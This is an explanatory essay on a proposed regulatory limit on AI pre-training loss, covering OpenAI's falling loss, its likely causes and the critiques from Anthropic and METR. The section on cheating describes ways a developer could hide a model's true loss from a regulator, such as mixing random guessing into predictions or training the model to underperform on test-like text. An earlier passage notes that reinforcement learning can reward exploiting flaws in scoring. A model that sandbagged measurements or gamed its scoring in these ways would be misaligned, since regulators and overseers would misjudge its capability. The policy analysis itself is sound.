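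That window could be close. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a loss of 0.761. In an analysis of 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain found that loss has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026. METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site. The table applies each rate to Astra's loss.

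| Fall in loss per year | Basis | Months to 0.70 | Months to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | Rate before the bend | 33 | 44 |
| 0.088 | Four times that rate | 8 | 11 |
| 0.156 | METR's main fit | 5 | 6 |
| 0.22 | Ten times the earlier rate | 3 | 4 |

The record also includes an internal model that METR left out of its fit. This model has a lower loss than Astra, so OpenAI may be closer to the window than its released models suggest.

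### Why the loss fell so quickly

The speed-up is surprising because, under the scaling laws, the curve should flatten when compute grows at a steady rate.

One explanation is that OpenAI went back to scaling up pre-training. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to do so for two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. That is enough time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size on chips that OpenAI already had. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for omitting it.

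OpenAI's record gives this some support. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to where it had been in early 2025. Anthropic's record also fits. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Since the change is sharpest at OpenAI, where progress had stalled, it looks at least partly like a recovery.

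However, more compute alone can hardly explain the whole fall. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 while compute rose 4- to 21-fold on Epoch AI's estimates, a fall of 0.02 to 0.045 for each tenfold increase in compute. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, loss fell by another 0.115. Even at the higher rate, this would have taken about 360 times GPT-4.5's compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP, about 16 times what the largest known data centre could perform in 90 days. Unless GPT-4.5's training went unusually badly, which would make the comparison misleading, better methods and data must have caused much of the fall. gw's account allows for this, since it includes two years of accumulated research.

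Data may matter more than anything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models after pairing the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each of those years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. These runs used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the proportions could be quite different at the frontier.

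If better data drove OpenAI's improvement, the kind of data matters too. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which is a good test because nobody else has published it and the model can't have memorised it. *GPT 4.5* quotes a member of the model's team calling the codebase the company's best text for testing. But a model trained on more or better code will predict that code better without necessarily improving as much at other things.

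The flat years before 2026 may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new method produced fewer, longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between the two models. The change would not explain the steep fall two years later.

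### What a limit on loss would miss

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss record. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He is more concerned with preventing AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have had the same result, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used twice that much compute, and its assumptions about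 OpenAI's reasoning models put o3 below the threshold.

The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index sped up. A METR note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, summarised by Techkoll, offers a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use long outputs, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of long outputs in different proportions over time. Both indexes let models write at length, so they would reflect gains from either.

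METR hypothesizes that better use of long outputs kept scores rising while loss was flat, and that lower loss has recently contributed more of the rise. It published this in a note that had less review than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, the trend in either loss or capability scores can break while the other stays steady, and a regulator who watches only one could badly misjudge the pace of progress.

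A limit would also change how developers behave, and Lorica reports two problems with this that Anthropic raised. Developers limited in pre-training would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems because it rewards whatever scores well, and that can include exploiting flaws in the scoring. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and so make a larger jump once the limit was raised.

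### Comparing companies, and cheating

Loss per token is a poor basis for a limit shared by several companies because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison of loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

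Several OpenAI employees responded that the adjustment was not hard to make and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. They are right that the arithmetic is simple. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the problem, but not the effect of the training data. Loss on one fixed text is not a fair measure for models trained on different datasets, so Patel and Han compared their models on ten benchmarks.

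To evade a limit on loss, a developer would have to make its model's loss look higher than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks this would be easy to do while barely reducing the abilities the developer cares about. One way might be to mix 5% random guessing into every prediction. The probability of the right token would fall from p to about 0.95p, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, but the model's first choice for each token would stay the same. At the 2026 rate, this rise in loss would hide about four months of progress.

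An auditor with access to the model would catch something so crude. Training the model to do slightly worse on text resembling the test would be harder to detect. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be easy, but thinks loss is otherwise harder to game than most alternatives.

The auditor would need access from the company, though. Measuring loss requires the base model's probabilities for each token, and companies usually sell the model after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can measure the loss of a base model with downloadable weights, but for closed models they depend on the developer. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures helped its competitors, which gives other developers a reason not to publish theirs. Outsiders can sometimes put an upper bound on compute without the company's help because large training runs require chips, buildings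 and electricity, but a model's loss leaves no comparable physical evidence.

Loss is harder to observe than training compute, but it reflects improvements in algorithms and data, so a limit on loss needs no correction as training becomes more efficient. Such a limit can also apply before a large run begins, because a developer can forecast the final loss from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because it reflects those improvements, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

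Stein-Perlman would rather limit research than the models it produces. If developers can't train models beyond some level but can keep experimenting, their methods will keep improving, and anyone who steals those methods could end the slowdown at once. Stein-Perlman prefers a cap on compute, followed by a required delay before developers deploy new models. A cap on a company's total compute would restrict experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and the shares of compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that it would mostly affect work outside the final training run. The cap would not stop researchers from finding methods that need less compute, and the regulator would still have to know how many chips each company was using.
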